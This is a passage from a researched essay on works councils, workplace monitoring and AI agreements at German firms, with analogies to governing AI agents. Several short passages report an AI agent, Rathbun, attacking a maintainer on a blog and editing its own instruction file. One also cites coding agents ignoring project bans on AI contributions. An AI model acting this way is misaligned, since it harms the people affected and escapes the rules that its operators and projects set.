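This counts against a large commitment effect, at least in the short run. But nearly all the participants were students, a session lasted about 40 minutes, and a minimum target differs from software that records everything a person does. Resentment in a call centre could take months to affect the work. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling also cite earlier work finding that the hidden costs of monitoring disappear when people regard it as legitimate. That supports the second half of the model's argument, because agreement with elected representatives is one plausible way to make monitoring legitimate.

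### Why employers may refuse a say that pays

Representation can raise profits, yet Germany needs a law to impose it. Freeman and Lazear (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils*, explain why by separating the total gain from its division. As a council gains power, the total that the firm and its workers produce together first rises, then falls as managers lose too much control. The workers' share of that total keeps rising. Suppose a firm and its workers produce 100 and the firm keeps 80%. With a council they would produce 110, but the firm would keep only 70%, or 77, so it refuses the council even though the total is larger. For the same reason, workers would choose more power for the council than is best for the total.

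In the worked example, representation adds 0.059 to the worker's payoff and 0.0055 to the employer's profit, so most of the benefit goes to the worker, who cannot introduce representation alone.

American firms tried voluntary councils in the 1920s. At their peak, these covered about 10% of the workforce in manufacturing, mining, transport and utilities, but most firms abandoned them over the following decade. Freeman and Lazear note that when business got worse, many firms took back the councils' limited powers and cut wages and jobs unilaterally. A developer or deployer that volunteers to give outsiders a say could withdraw it just as easily.

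### Outsiders do no work for the deployer

Outsiders are in a worse position than the worker in this model, because the deployer's profit usually doesn't depend on how hard outsiders work. Giving Scott Shambaugh a say over what Rathbun could publish would have limited the agent without making anybody work harder for its operator. This case is close to the last row of the table, where the employer accepts limits and gets no commitment in return. Such a deployer has no financial reason to offer outsiders a say, and some reason to resist giving them one.

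Open-source software is a partial exception. *You can contribute if you* (2026) points out that AI has made contributions easier to produce but not easier to review, so maintainers' attention is now scarce. An operator who wants its agent's patches accepted needs maintainers to put effort into reviewing them. They might do so more willingly if they had helped write the rules for agents, much like the worker in the model. But the operator loses little if a project is unwelcoming, and most outsiders have nothing to withhold.

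Something else would have to make a say worth the deployer's while.

**Liability.** A deployer could be liable for the harm its agents do. In the model in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a deployer spends on checking its agents' work until more checking would cost more than it saves in liability. If the deployer pays for almost none of the harm, checking falls to the minimum. The model doesn't cover representation, but similar logic should apply to giving outsiders a say. They are often the first to know where an agent causes trouble, and this knowledge is worth money to a deployer that has to pay for the harm.

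Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, build such an incentive into a scheme in which affected people authorise an agent to run. They accept that a deployer will not adopt this kind of constraint as a product feature, so their scheme limits its liability in return. The deployer posts a bond, which caps its liability as long as the agent stays within the authorised limits. If the agent goes outside them, there is no cap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has a 5% chance of causing harm worth $1 million. Without a cap, the deployer expects to pay $50,000. With a bond of $200,000, it expects to pay $10,000, so it would accept giving affected people a say if this cost it no more than $40,000. But if the harm occurred, the affected people would bear the other $800,000 unless somebody else compensated them.

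Liability also requires knowing whom to sue. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes how the web page an agent reads, the model that follows it and the authority that lets the agent act can together cause a harmful order. Without a record of these steps, a court cannot divide up the blame. Rathbun's operator was anonymous, so they would not have been held liable.

Many outsiders control a site or project that agents use, and they can deny them access. In 2026 GitHub began letting projects turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, according to *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026). Other projects rely on written rules. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) quotes several rules that allow help from AI but forbid unsupervised agents, some with a permanent ban as the penalty.

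A written ban is weak without a technical barrier. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) found that every coding agent it tested failed to obey bans on AI contributions, wherever the project put the text. A barrier works better but has a downside for the outsider. For example, the project behind the data-transfer tool curl ended its paid programme for reports of security flaws in February 2026. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) reports that submissions had risen to about eight times the normal rate and that none were valid. Closing the programme stopped the surge in submissions, but it also removed the reward for people with genuine reports.

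The law may not support a site that wants to keep agents out. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an order that had barred an AI company, Perplexity, from using its shopping agent to buy on Amazon. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to show that the tool had "accessed" its servers in breach of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the court treated the user as the one who accesses the site. The court left its ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The ruling is preliminary and does not oblige Amazon to let the agent in. But if a company of Amazon's size has to rely on technical blocks, a volunteer project probably does too.

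Access is still the closest substitute for effort, because the deployer wants it and the outsider can withhold it. It could give maintainers, publishers and shops real bargaining power, particularly if many of them set the same terms. People who don't run a site or project would not gain any bargaining power this way.

Concern for its reputation gives a company that runs agents under its own name some reason to listen to complaints, because bad publicity can drive away customers. This puts little pressure on an anonymous operator, or on the model companies when, as with Rathbun, it is hard to tell whose model the agent used. It also favours outsiders who can attract attention. Shambaugh was able to write a detailed account that the press picked up, which most people affected by an agent could not do.

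## Statistical comparisons and a laboratory experiment on worker representation

Burdin and colleagues tested their model with the 2019 European Company Survey, in which managers at more than 21,000 workplaces with at least ten employees answered questions about technology, management and staff representation. The economists left out Malta and Cyprus, which had too few workplaces, leaving 26 countries.

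About 25% of the workplaces had a trade union, a works council or another official body that represented staff. About 27% used "data analytics to monitor employee performance". Managers could only answer that question yes or no, so a call centre that looks at team averages counts the same as one that scores every conversation.

### Slightly more monitoring where workers have representatives

Within the same country and industry, workplaces with representatives were 9.1 percentage points more likely to use monitoring. Most of that gap probably isn't due to representation, because larger workplaces are more likely to have both. When the economists controlled for size, age, ownership and whether the firm had other sites, the gap fell to 3.4 points. With their full set of controls it was 3.6 points, with a range of 2 to 5 after allowing for sampling error.

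Bad relations with the representatives might explain why employers monitor more. If so, the gap should have shrunk when the economists controlled for strikes and a poor working atmosphere, but it stayed at 3.6 points. The gap was larger, at 6.0 points, in countries where representatives have special legal rights over monitoring. That fits the idea that the rights themselves matter, although the margins of error overlap. On the other hand, the gap was smaller for works councils (3.2 points) and unions (2.9) than for other official bodies (5.1), such as joint consultative committees.

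The same survey allows a rough test of the model's two mechanisms. If representatives weaken the threat of dismissal, employers should have less use for monitoring where representatives have a lot of influence over dismissals, but the data don't show this. Monitoring was more common where representatives had more influence over training. Where managers rated that influence moderate or great, monitoring was 6.4 points more common than in workplaces without representatives, compared with 1.9 points where they rated it small or nonexistent. The pattern was similar for influence over working time and the organisation of work.

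The model's other mechanism is that representatives restore some of the goodwill that monitoring destroys. This should matter most where work depends on motivation or on solving unfamiliar problems. Three tests using measures of motivation found no difference. A fourth, using the share of staff who did complex work, found a gap of 8.9 points where more than 80% did, 1.4 points where between 20% and 80% did, and 1.6 points where nobody did, so the gap doesn't rise steadily with that share. Together, the four tests give the theory only weak support.

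### Workplaces just above and below a legal threshold

Workplaces with representatives may differ from the others in ways the survey didn't measure, such as having better managers. To better isolate the effect of representation, Burdin and colleagues used regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above and just below a cut-off. In many countries, employees gain the right to representatives only when the workforce reaches a certain size. The threshold is 15 in Italy, 20 in Finland and 50 in France, Spain and the Netherlands. A French firm with 51 employees is probably much like one with 48, except that its staff have this right. If monitoring is sharply more common in firms just above the threshold than in those just below it, representation could be the reason.

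The economists measured each workplace's size relative to its own country's threshold, then compared workplaces within four employees of it on either side, about 1,900 in total. They chose this range because the workplaces above and below the threshold still looked similar in age, profits, ownership changes and market conditions. Representation and monitoring were each 4.6 percentage points more common above the threshold than below it.

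This comparison could not include Germany and Austria, two of the countries with the strongest rights over monitoring, because their threshold is five employees and the survey starts at ten.

The jump in monitoring is implausibly large for an effect of representation, because it equals the jump in representation itself. For every 100 workplaces that cross the threshold, about five gain representatives and the number that monitor staff rises by about five. If representation is the only thing that changes at the threshold, all five workplaces that gain representatives would have to start monitoring because of them, and none could have been monitoring already. But 27% of all workplaces monitor their staff. If the same share of these five already did, monitoring could rise by 3.4 points at most. The ordinary comparison, with its gap of 3.6 points, would predict a rise of less than 0.2 points.

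Burdin and colleagues report the two jumps separately and do not divide one by the other. The last column of this table does so:

| Workplaces compared | Rise in representation (points) | Rise in monitoring (points) | Monitoring divided by representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 employees from the threshold | 5.9 | 3.3 (not significant) | 0.56 |
| Up to 4 employees | 4.6 | 4.6 | 1.00 |
| Up to 4 employees, firms with a single site | 4.7 | 3.8 (not significant) | 0.81 |
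| Up to 5 employees | 5.3 | 5.4 | 1.02 |
| Up to 11 employees | 7.7 | 6.4 | 0.83 |
| Up to 15 employees | 6.7 | 7.1 | 1.06 |

A ratio above 1 is impossible if representation is the only cause. A second outcome has the same problem. The economists also rated workplaces on a scale from 0 (no use of such technology) through 1 (stable or falling use of monitoring) to 2 (growing use), and the average rose by 0.157 at the threshold. Dividing that rise by 4.6 points implies that gaining representatives moves a workplace up the scale by 3.4, although the maximum possible move is 2. The two figures come from slightly different samples, but that can hardly explain so large a number.

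Chance may explain part of it. With a sample of this size, the true jump in monitoring could be anywhere from about half a point to nearly nine. Other regulations might also begin at the same thresholds and change how firms manage their staff. A third possibility is more consistent with a causal interpretation. The economists note that in some countries, employees below the threshold already have some rights and those above it have stronger ones. Crossing the threshold could then make an existing body more powerful without increasing the number of workplaces that have one. The survey can't show how often that happens.

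The first row of the table also gives reason for caution. It covers the workplaces closest to the threshold, which should give the fairest comparison, but the rise in monitoring there is smaller and could easily be chance. The rise on the three-step scale does survive in this group. As a check, the economists looked for jumps at sizes where there should be none and found nothing significant. However, monitoring rose by 5.6 points at one of these false thresholds, more than at the real one, and that rise was not significant mainly because the sample was small.

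Because the survey was done at a single time, it also can't show whether representatives or monitoring came first. It is old for this subject too. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), by TUAC, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD, describes a later survey of more than 6,000 managers in six countries. That survey found that an average of 79% of firms in the European countries had tools for algorithmic management, a broader category than monitoring.

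So the 2019 data are decent evidence against the claim that representatives prevent monitoring in European workplaces, but poor evidence that representatives lead employers to introduce it.

### Digital equipment in German workplaces

Burdin and colleagues acknowledge that earlier German results on digital technology in general point the other way. Those results come from the IAB Establishment Panel, a yearly survey of German workplaces by the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency. In 2016, managers rated from 1 to 10 how well their workplace was equipped with digital technologies, such as smart factories, data analysis and cloud services, compared with others in their sector. Workplaces with a works council averaged 5.8, and otherwise similar workplaces without one averaged 6.1.

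In workplaces where the whole staff did physically heavy work, those with a council scored slightly higher, at 5.7 against 5.6. Councils there may welcome machines that take over the lifting. But when the analysts reweighted the workplaces to make the two groups more alike, the evidence for this exception became much weaker, while the overall gap of 0.3 points hardly changed.

The surveys measured different things, which is one reason they can show more monitoring but less digital equipment in workplaces with representatives. In the European data, a company with one monitoring tool counts as a yes, even if its machinery is behind the rest of its sector. The German figure is also a manager's opinion, and a manager who has spent months negotiating over new software may give a lower rating than one who hasn't.

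Another possible reason is that German works councils have a veto, while many representatives elsewhere have only a right to be consulted. If vetoes hold technology back and consultation does not, both results could be right. However, the 6.0-point gap in countries with special rights over monitoring counts against this. I think it is more likely that both effects are small and change sign easily when the question changes.

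### Robots, retraining and the people who keep their jobs

A study of industrial robots has better data on what happened before and after the technology arrived. In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) followed 17,721 production workers in 718 German plants. They paired workers in plants that bought their first robots between 2015 and 2018 with similar workers in plants that had none. Each pair worked in the same industry, and either both workers had a works council or neither did. They could then compare the effect of robots in plants with and without a council.

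Where there was a council, workers in plants with new robots were about 4 percentage points more likely to keep their jobs there than their counterparts in plants without robots. Robots brought no such benefit in plants without a council. Workers aged 55 and over gained most, because those who lost their jobs had more trouble finding new ones. Councils raised older workers' chance of having any job by about 2 percentage points. Among workers in routine manual jobs who stayed at the plant, wages were about 3.5% higher with a council, because they avoided the pay cuts that such workers suffered at plants without one.

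Councils made this difference to job security only where employers could easily replace staff, because plants without a council also kept their workers when labor was scarce. A formal right therefore helps most when the other side could otherwise ignore the people who hold it.

Findeisen and colleagues also compared the plants themselves, though they describe these results as patterns rather than causal effects. They found no significant difference between plants with and without a council in how many bought robots. Only 1.6% of the plants without earlier robots bought any in those years. The best estimate is that this share was 0.4 percentage points lower in plants with a council, with a margin of error from 1.2 points lower to 0.4 points higher. The data therefore can't rule out that councils prevented a large share of purchases.

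That matters for the explanation the economists prefer. They suggest that a council makes it more expensive to replace workers, so a robot has to bring a larger gain to be worth buying. If the council's demands for retraining and job security cost €60,000, a plant would still buy a robot that saves €100,000, but not one that saves €50,000. The robots that plants still buy would be more productive on average, but there would be fewer of them unless something else led plants to buy more.

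The plants that bought robots fit the first half of this story. After the purchase, those with a council had about 30% more value added per worker than those without. Before it, the gap was about 12% and could have been chance. Plants with a council also had a larger share of their robots behind safety fences, by 17 percentage points. Findeisen and colleagues treat fenced robots as higher in quality because they tend to be large, versatile and productive, while unfenced ones are built to work alongside people. I would not put too much weight on this, since it rests on 187 plants and a fence reflects the kind of production at least as much as the quality of the robot.

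Training is closer to something a council can negotiate. In the year before the robots arrived and the year they arrived, the share of workers in training was 14.5 percentage points higher in plants with a council. The gap was about 5 points in earlier years and about 7 afterwards. The timing suggests that councils got employers to retrain staff for the new machines, although each figure has a margin of about 11 points either way.

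Robots also differ from monitoring technology in that they threaten jobs more than privacy, and a council can use its rights over dismissals as well as its veto over monitoring.

### Which practices get past the council

Counting how many workplaces use a technology can miss what a council does if it lets through some versions and stops others. Grund, Sliwka and Titz (2023), in *Works Councils as Gatekeepers*, put this idea into a short model. A firm adopts a new monitoring practice if

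π + κu ≥ 0

where π is the effect on profit, u is the effect on workers' wellbeing, and κ is the weight that the firm has to give to wellbeing. A works council raises κ. With invented numbers, two practices in a call centre might come out like this:

| Practice | π | u | Total with κ = 0.2 (no council) | Total with κ = 1 (council) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's scores on a screen on the wall | +3 | −4 | +2.2, adopted | −1, rejected |
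| Scores that only the worker and a trainer see | −1 | +3 | −0.4, rejected | +2, adopted |

The call centre has one monitoring practice in either case, so its manager would give the same answer in the European survey. This follows from the model's assumption that good and bad effects are equally likely. Under that assumption, a firm adopts half of all possible practices whatever weight it gives to its workers, and the council changes which ones it adopts.

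If the model is right, workers should be happier about the practices that a council has let through. Grund and colleagues tested this with a German survey of 7,769 employees and their 1,053 firms from 2014, 2016 and 2018. They studied formal performance appraisals and feedback interviews, and employees rated their job satisfaction from 0 to 10. When people began to have appraisals or interviews, their satisfaction rose significantly more in firms with a council than in firms without one, where the economists detected no change.

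The difference came from workplaces without a collective agreement. The model predicts this too, because a council adds less where a union has already made the employer take account of workers' wishes.

The test compares the same person at different times, which removes many differences between people. But most people in the survey appear only once. The economists had 9,857 observations, so at most about 2,100 people can have answered more than once. About 85% of the sample worked in firms with a council, so the finding of no change without a council may rest on about 300 people or fewer. Employers might also introduce appraisals for different reasons in the two kinds of firm, for example to prepare promotions in one and dismissals in the other.

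Grund and colleagues found that councils also affect whether managers carry out a practice at all. Among firms that said they appraised all employees, employees were more likely to report having an appraisal if the firm had a council. Supervisors may find it easier to apply a procedure that staff accept. If so, people are more likely to follow an agreed rule than an imposed one.

Appraisals and interviews need no technology, so the study is only indirect evidence about monitoring software. The journal version, *Works councils as gatekeepers* (2024), uses "management practices" in its title instead of monitoring practices, which seems a fairer description.

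### An experiment in three factories

Surveys can show that workers are happier with one firm's system than with another's, but not which feature made the difference. An experiment can test this by changing the system while keeping the people the same. Milanez (2025), in *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, ran one for the OECD in which workers at three German manufacturing firms took part in a simulation of an algorithmic management system. The OECD lists fifteen uses of such software, including allocating schedules, measuring work speed, tracking location and setting targets.

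Milanez altered the simulated system in ways that affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the system's design and were able to agree on one. They judged that the agreed design kept the firm's productivity gains and made the jobs better.

This is the most direct evidence here that giving workers a say can improve the design of a system without making it useless to the employer. Trying out versions of a system also has a practical advantage over negotiating from a list of functions, because a worker who has tried two versions of a scheduling tool can explain what is wrong with one of them without knowing how either works. A developer could run a similar trial with software maintainers before releasing a coding agent.

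Three firms can show that such an agreement is possible, but not how often consultation produces one. Even complete success at all three would not establish a high success rate, because a method that works only half the time would achieve it one time in eight. The firms also had works councils and were willing to let a researcher experiment with their staff, so relations between managers and workers were probably better than average. Milanez calls for studies with more participants and in other sectors and countries.

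The productivity result needs particular care because it depends on what the participants believed about the agreed design, and people who have just reached a compromise have some reason to think well of it. A firm that installed the system could measure output and staff turnover over several months and might find smaller gains. A simulation also doesn't put anybody's pay or job at risk, and both sides may bargain harder when pay and jobs are at stake.

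The experiment was also about consultation, while German law gives the council a veto over monitoring. Managers in these firms presumably knew that they would need the council's agreement to install a real system. That may partly explain why they were willing to compromise in the simulation. If so, consultation would work less well without a veto behind it.

### Delay and capture are hard to see in these data

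A survey that records only whether a company uses monitoring doesn't measure how long the company spent negotiating. It counts a company that waited two years for its council's signature as a user, just like one that installed the software in a week, and it counts a company still negotiating as a non-user, just like one that never wanted the software. The robot data include the year of the first purchase but not the year management first proposed it, so they don't measure the delay either.

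The European figures loosely limit how long councils could be delaying monitoring. If monitoring spread by 3 percentage points a year, an invented number, and every council held it up for a year, workplaces with councils would be about 3 points behind. They are 3.6 points ahead, so long delays everywhere are unlikely unless employers with councils were much more inclined to monitor to begin with. A few very long delays would not be detectable in these figures.

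Capture is even harder to detect, because a council controlled by the employer would approve whatever monitoring the employer wanted, producing the same extra monitoring that Burdin and colleagues attribute to trust. They found more monitoring where managers described the council as influential than where they described it as passive, but a manager might well describe a friendly council as influential. The evidence from workers is better on this point, because a council that served only the employer would be unlikely to make staff happier about appraisals or protect the wages of people whose work a robot could do.

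The robot study shows that a council leaves out people who might otherwise have been hired. Around the time the robots arrived, plants with a council hired about seven fewer people in the first half of the year than similar plants without one. The average across all plants was 14 hires. Total employment did not differ, so existing staff kept jobs that newcomers would otherwise have got. Those newcomers had no vote in the council, and it had no duty to consider them.

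## Company case studies: what representatives changed in the systems

Surveys show little about how representatives changed a system's design, but case studies show more because researchers read the agreements and interview the people who negotiated them. The most detailed case studies come from telecommunications and IT companies.

### Screen recording in a Norwegian call centre

*Research offers insight into AI protections for workers* (Greco, 2023) summarises a study by Virginia Doellgast, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady that compared call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Norway and one in Germany. Management at the Norwegian company introduced AI software that increased surveillance, along with a video system that could record workers' computer screens. The union and management could not agree on limits, so the union went to the Norwegian Data Protection Authority,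 which ruled that the monitoring system broke the law. Management then resumed negotiations.

Doellgast, Appalla and colleagues (2025) describe the outcome in *Global case studies of social dialogue on AI and algorithmic management*, a collection for the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. The company agreed to restrict video monitoring and speech analytics (software that analyses recorded calls). It consulted the unions about a training platform that checks for gaps in people's skills as they work. Management kept an AI speech analytics tool, but a taskforce that included the unions took away much of management's power to use it to assess individual workers.

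The Norwegian union had no power comparable to the German veto, and the regulator could help only because the screen recording was illegal. If it had been lawful, the union would have needed another form of pressure. But Doellgast points out that Norwegian data protection law covers every worker, while many German workers have no agreement or only a weak works council. Outsiders affected by AI agents have no council either, so a regulator that accepts complaints from anyone may be more useful to them than a German-style veto.

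### What Deutsche Telekom's call centres may record

The German company in the call-centre study is probably Deutsche Telekom, because its rules match Deutsche Telekom's. Management must consult the works council before buying new technology and must set out its digitalisation plans in advance. If the company is Deutsche Telekom, the study and the better-known accounts of its AI rules describe the same success.

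The tools at issue included speech analytics, AI apps for coaching staff and software for analysing the workforce. The council wanted to protect privacy and stop management from using the tools to control employees more closely. Doellgast and colleagues report that managers now get performance data only for groups of at least five people. Employees can see their own figures and decide whether to show them to their team leader, who is not allowed to ask for them. The company cannot use speech analytics to monitor employees' emotions, and it cannot simply switch on AI coaching apps.

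The council took the same approach to ordinary office software. Managers can see only the parts of an employee's Outlook calendar that matter for a project. The company may not use the videoconferencing program Webex to measure working time. Employees do not have to turn on their cameras, and nobody may record team meetings or training.

Other tools were introduced with more control for the people using them. Equitable Growth's *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, a policy brief by Doellgast and Nell Geiser, describes an AI assistant that looks up information during calls and that staff could choose whether to use. Most did, and they helped correct its mistakes. Under a 2024 agreement, employees also choose their own shifts and an AI system then works out the best roster. This arrangement gave management the flexible staffing it wanted.

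According to the brief, managers saw the benefits in better service scores and more problems solved on the first call. The brief does not compare these results with those of similar call centres without such agreements, so something else may have caused the improvement. Geiser is also research director of the Communications Workers of America, a union that negotiates such agreements. The take-up of the assistant is better evidence, because staff who distrusted it could have ignored it.

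Not everybody gained. Under a 2010 agreement at Deutsche Telekom, automation should first reduce subcontracting. This protected the company's own staff, but contractors' employees, who do not elect Deutsche Telekom's works council, would lose work first.

### The AI Manifesto and its five risk levels

In October 2022 Deutsche Telekom's management and its group works council signed an agreement called the AI Manifesto. Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Human-centered AI through employee participation*, using company documents and interviews with council members. The manifesto requires that employees know when they are dealing with a learning machine. Only a person may make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on staff, and employees affected by a machine's conclusions can ask for a review. AI may not analyse or influence employees' emotions.

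The council also gets information about a planned system, including its data sources, a description of the model and a plan for emergencies. After launch, it can demand an unscheduled check if there are signs that somebody is using the system in breach of the agreement. A group of experts from both sides sees how the company trained and tested the system, and the results.

To decide how much attention a system needs, the council sorts it by the harm it could do to employees:

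| Level | Possible harm | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little or none | The system needs no rules of its own. |
| 2 | Some, for example because employees decide less for themselves | Management has to be open about the system and assess its risks. |
| 3 and 4 | Regular or significant, for example from sensors that record behaviour | The system needs approval in advance, or the company may not use it. |
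| 5 | Unacceptable, because the system could monitor people and affect their pay | The council refuses, unless an evaluation rules out these functions. |

As the last row shows, management has a direct reason to change a design, because the council may accept the rest of the system if management removes the monitoring function and can show that it has done so.

The council used to negotiate a separate agreement for each new tool, which took too long once AI systems began to arrive quickly. Now one set of rules covers all IT systems. Management announces a plan as early as possible, and the council helps write a profile of the system. If the two sides find no problem in the profile, they close it and the general rules apply. Otherwise they renegotiate only the parts that don't fit.

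Council members told Haipeter and colleagues that they had rarely needed their veto, and that when they did, it was often because of a misunderstanding. Vetoes may be rare because management now proposes only systems it expects to pass, or because the council is too lenient. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, because it describes the procedure in detail but doesn't follow any AI system through it. A year after the signing, the company was still learning how to apply the rules.

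Deutsche Telekom is also an unusually favourable place for such an agreement. Nearly 80% of its staff belong to a union, the German state owned almost a third of its shares in 2022, and the company develops AI tools itself. Most companies that use AI agents will buy them, and Haipeter and colleagues warn that representatives have much less influence over AI bought from outside.

### IBM and Siemens

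IBM Germany signed an AI agreement in 2020, two years before Deutsche Telekom. An older agreement already stopped managers from using data in the IT system to review individuals' behaviour or performance. Council members, personnel staff and IBM's own IT specialists first learned about the technology together in workshops, where they also collected topics for the new agreement.

The agreement sorts uses of AI into three groups. The company may use AI for training recommendations that only the employee and the direct supervisor can see. Using AI for career planning requires further oversight or negotiation. The agreement forbids automated decisions with immediate effects on employees unless a human oversees them. An ethics council with members from both sides hears complaints about AI tools and can correct a system's recommendations.

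Siemens had no general AI agreement in 2023, but its works council had established guidelines on data protection and storage, as well as "AI cards" that describe what each application does and how it might affect jobs and working conditions. The council usually acted only after the company had introduced a system.

All three companies operate under the same law, so the law alone can't explain the differences. Haipeter and colleagues emphasise union strength, expertise on the council and a tradition of cooperation. But Siemens is a huge company too, and its council had help from experts at IG Metall, the metalworkers' union. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) also compares works council initiatives at three German information and communications technology companies to investigate what conditions workers need to influence AI tools.

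The definition of AI is one practical obstacle. Haipeter and colleagues describe conflicts in which employers counted only self-learning systems as AI, which would have left the council with less to decide. Even IBM had not fully settled what its agreement covered.

### Types of change

The changes that representatives have won fall into seven types:

| Type of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Data not collected | The delivery company UPS has to disable cameras that face its drivers and may not install new ones. |
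| Results only for groups | Deutsche Telekom's managers see performance data for groups of five or more. |
| Access limits | Deutsche Telekom's team leaders may not ask to see an employee's own figures. |
| Deletion | Siemens has guidelines on data storage. |
| No use for discipline | The British parcel company Parcelforce may not use vehicle data as a tool for punishing drivers. |
| Human review | Employees of Spanish banks can ask for a person to intervene in an automated decision. |
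| Audit rights | Deutsche Telekom's council can demand an unscheduled check. |

The evidence on deletion is the weakest, since Haipeter and colleagues give no actual dates for Siemens. All seven types limit the data a company holds or what managers may do with the results. Representatives less often change what the software itself does. Under a union agreement in Britain, for example, the delivery company Hermes had to reprogram its payment system so that couriers got at least the minimum wage and received their bonuses automatically.

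Hotel housekeepers in Las Vegas had always chosen the order in which they cleaned their rooms, until one employer introduced a phone app that set the order for them. Their union had won the right to bargain over new technology during the life of its contract, and it used that right to request the app's data. A member's son wrote a program that found hundreds of cases in which a housekeeper had cleaned more rooms than the contract allowed. The housekeepers also wrote down where the app sent them, and the union used these notes to map their zigzag routes.

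The housekeepers then insisted that the app's developers come to the negotiations, and showed them the maps. The resulting agreement restored the housekeepers' discretion and made excessive workloads easier to detect. This account comes from a researcher at the union, so the employer might describe the events differently. Still, the case is one of the few in which affected people negotiated with a developer as well as a deployer. The housekeepers found the fault using the app's records and their own notes, without seeing its code.

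### Three clauses rewritten for an AI agent

A clause about monitoring software can often become a rule in an agent's specification. The table uses the clauses from Deutsche Telekom and Parcelforce and one from Boliden, a Swedish mining company. Boliden's system locates workers by wifi but identifies them only by anonymous numbers. In an emergency, a union representative has to enter a password before anyone can see the names.

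| Source | Rule for an agent | What software can enforce | What needs inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | Report on performance only for groups of at least five. | The database returns nothing for a smaller group. | Whether managers combine reports to identify somebody |
| Boliden | Do not connect a record with a name unless a representative has unlocked it in an emergency. | The agent cannot reach the names without the password. | Whether there was a real emergency |
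| Parcelforce | Do not use driving data to propose or support disciplinary action. | The agent has no access to disciplinary files. | Whether a manager punished a driver because of the agent's report |

Checking group size is not enough to enforce the Deutsche Telekom rule, because a manager can compare overlapping groups. Suppose six people average 50 calls a day, or 300 in total. The manager then requests the same group without Anna, and the other five average 48, or 240 in total. Both groups are large enough, but the manager can now work out that Anna took 60 calls. The software would also have to refuse requests for groups that overlap too much, or report only on fixed teams.

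Coding agents have ignored written bans on AI contributions, so enforcement is much more reliable when the agent lacks the access needed to break the rule. Boliden's arrangement also prevents management from quietly using the names for something else, because a representative holds the password.

The Parcelforce rule depends mostly on inspection, because software cannot determine why a manager punished somebody. An inspector would need the agent's logs and the personnel files. Parcelforce's agreement makes inspection easier by giving local union representatives the same training on the vehicle data as depot managers, and outsiders would need similar training.

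Some of the methods would only partly work for outsiders. A software project could hold a key that an agent needs to post there, but such a key would not have stopped the agent Rathbun from attacking Scott Shambaugh on a separate blog.

### Negotiating before the purchase: the moderated specification dialogue

Schröter (2023) argues in *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* ("The co-determined algorithm") that representatives need to get involved much earlier when dealing with AI. The argument draws on PROTIS-BIT, a 2021–2023 project with a regional branch of IG Metall and two networks that support employee representatives. Representatives from car making, engineering, IT, services and education reported on new software in their workplaces.

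Companies usually try out new software in one department, evaluate the trial and then negotiate an agreement. This works for a spreadsheet, whose functions don't change with use. But some AI systems change as they take in new data, so an agreement may describe a version that no longer exists. Schröter adds that, according to software developers, companies can correct some complex systems after launch only at immense cost, or not at all. The project therefore recommends binding negotiations before a company buys, tests or introduces such a system.

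Representatives should start with five questions:

1. Which work processes will the system change, inside the company and between companies?
2. Which decisions will the company hand over to it, and how?
3. What will this do to the organisation of work?
4. Will work move away from the site, or will some employees have too much of it?
5. Can people reverse the system's decisions?

Councils should move on to data protection, health and safety, training and job losses only after that. A council that starts with data protection might get good data rules without noticing that the software will reorganise everybody's work.

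Next, the representatives turn their answers into criteria for designing and approving the system. They bring these to the moderated specification dialogue, where they discuss the system's requirements with IT specialists on equal terms. They draw on employees' experience and can bring in outside experts. The purpose is to build the agreed standards into the software as well as write them into a works agreement. For example, if a call centre wanted AI to distribute calls, the representatives might require that staff can hand back a call without a penalty. The company could then reject any supplier whose product doesn't allow this.

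Schröter (2026), a longer report of the same name, adds a co-determination plan and a checklist to the dialogue. The publisher's summary, *Der mitbestimmte Algorithmus* (Hans-Böckler-Stiftung), mentions training and trials in administration and production but gives no results. Support for the dialogue therefore comes mainly from Schröter's reasoning and from representatives' reports from their own workplaces.

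Early talks have some support among employers. *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), a guide from the CHRO Association, an American association of personnel directors, advises companies to involve their labour relations staff before they decide to buy an AI tool. It says companies that brief the works council before any particular system is under discussion report shorter negotiations. In 2020, Royal Mail in Britain agreed to consult its union while a new technology was still a concept. It limited trials to 90 days and set the criteria for success beforehand.

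People find it hard to specify a system they have never used. In the OECD's factory experiment, workers tried different designs in a simulation. A company could address the problem by running such a simulation before it signs a contract with a supplier.

Another objection is that most current language models do not keep learning while people use them. But an agent can change in other ways, such as when the deployer switches to a new model. In 2023 Schröter classed software that changes its own task and rules as a future technology, but by 2026 the agent Rathbun could edit its own instruction file. An agreement on an agent would therefore have to specify which changes need fresh approval.

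### From the agreement to daily practice

Krzywdzinski (2024), in *Between control and participation*, divides the introduction of algorithmic management into three phases: setting goals, producing data and using the data. The study covers a logistics company that automated storage, picking and inspection. Negotiations with the works council stopped management from using the new software to cut jobs or raise performance targets. But workers had no continuing part in introducing the system, which the researchers attribute to management knowing much more about it. The council had a real influence on the goals but apparently much less on how data was produced and used.

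Distance can cause similar problems. At Deutsche Telekom, a 27-member group council negotiates the AI rules, then has to explain and defend them to nearly a thousand local council members. *Negotiating artificial intelligence at the company level*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that in international companies, the people a council negotiates with over AI often work abroad and don't know German co-determination.

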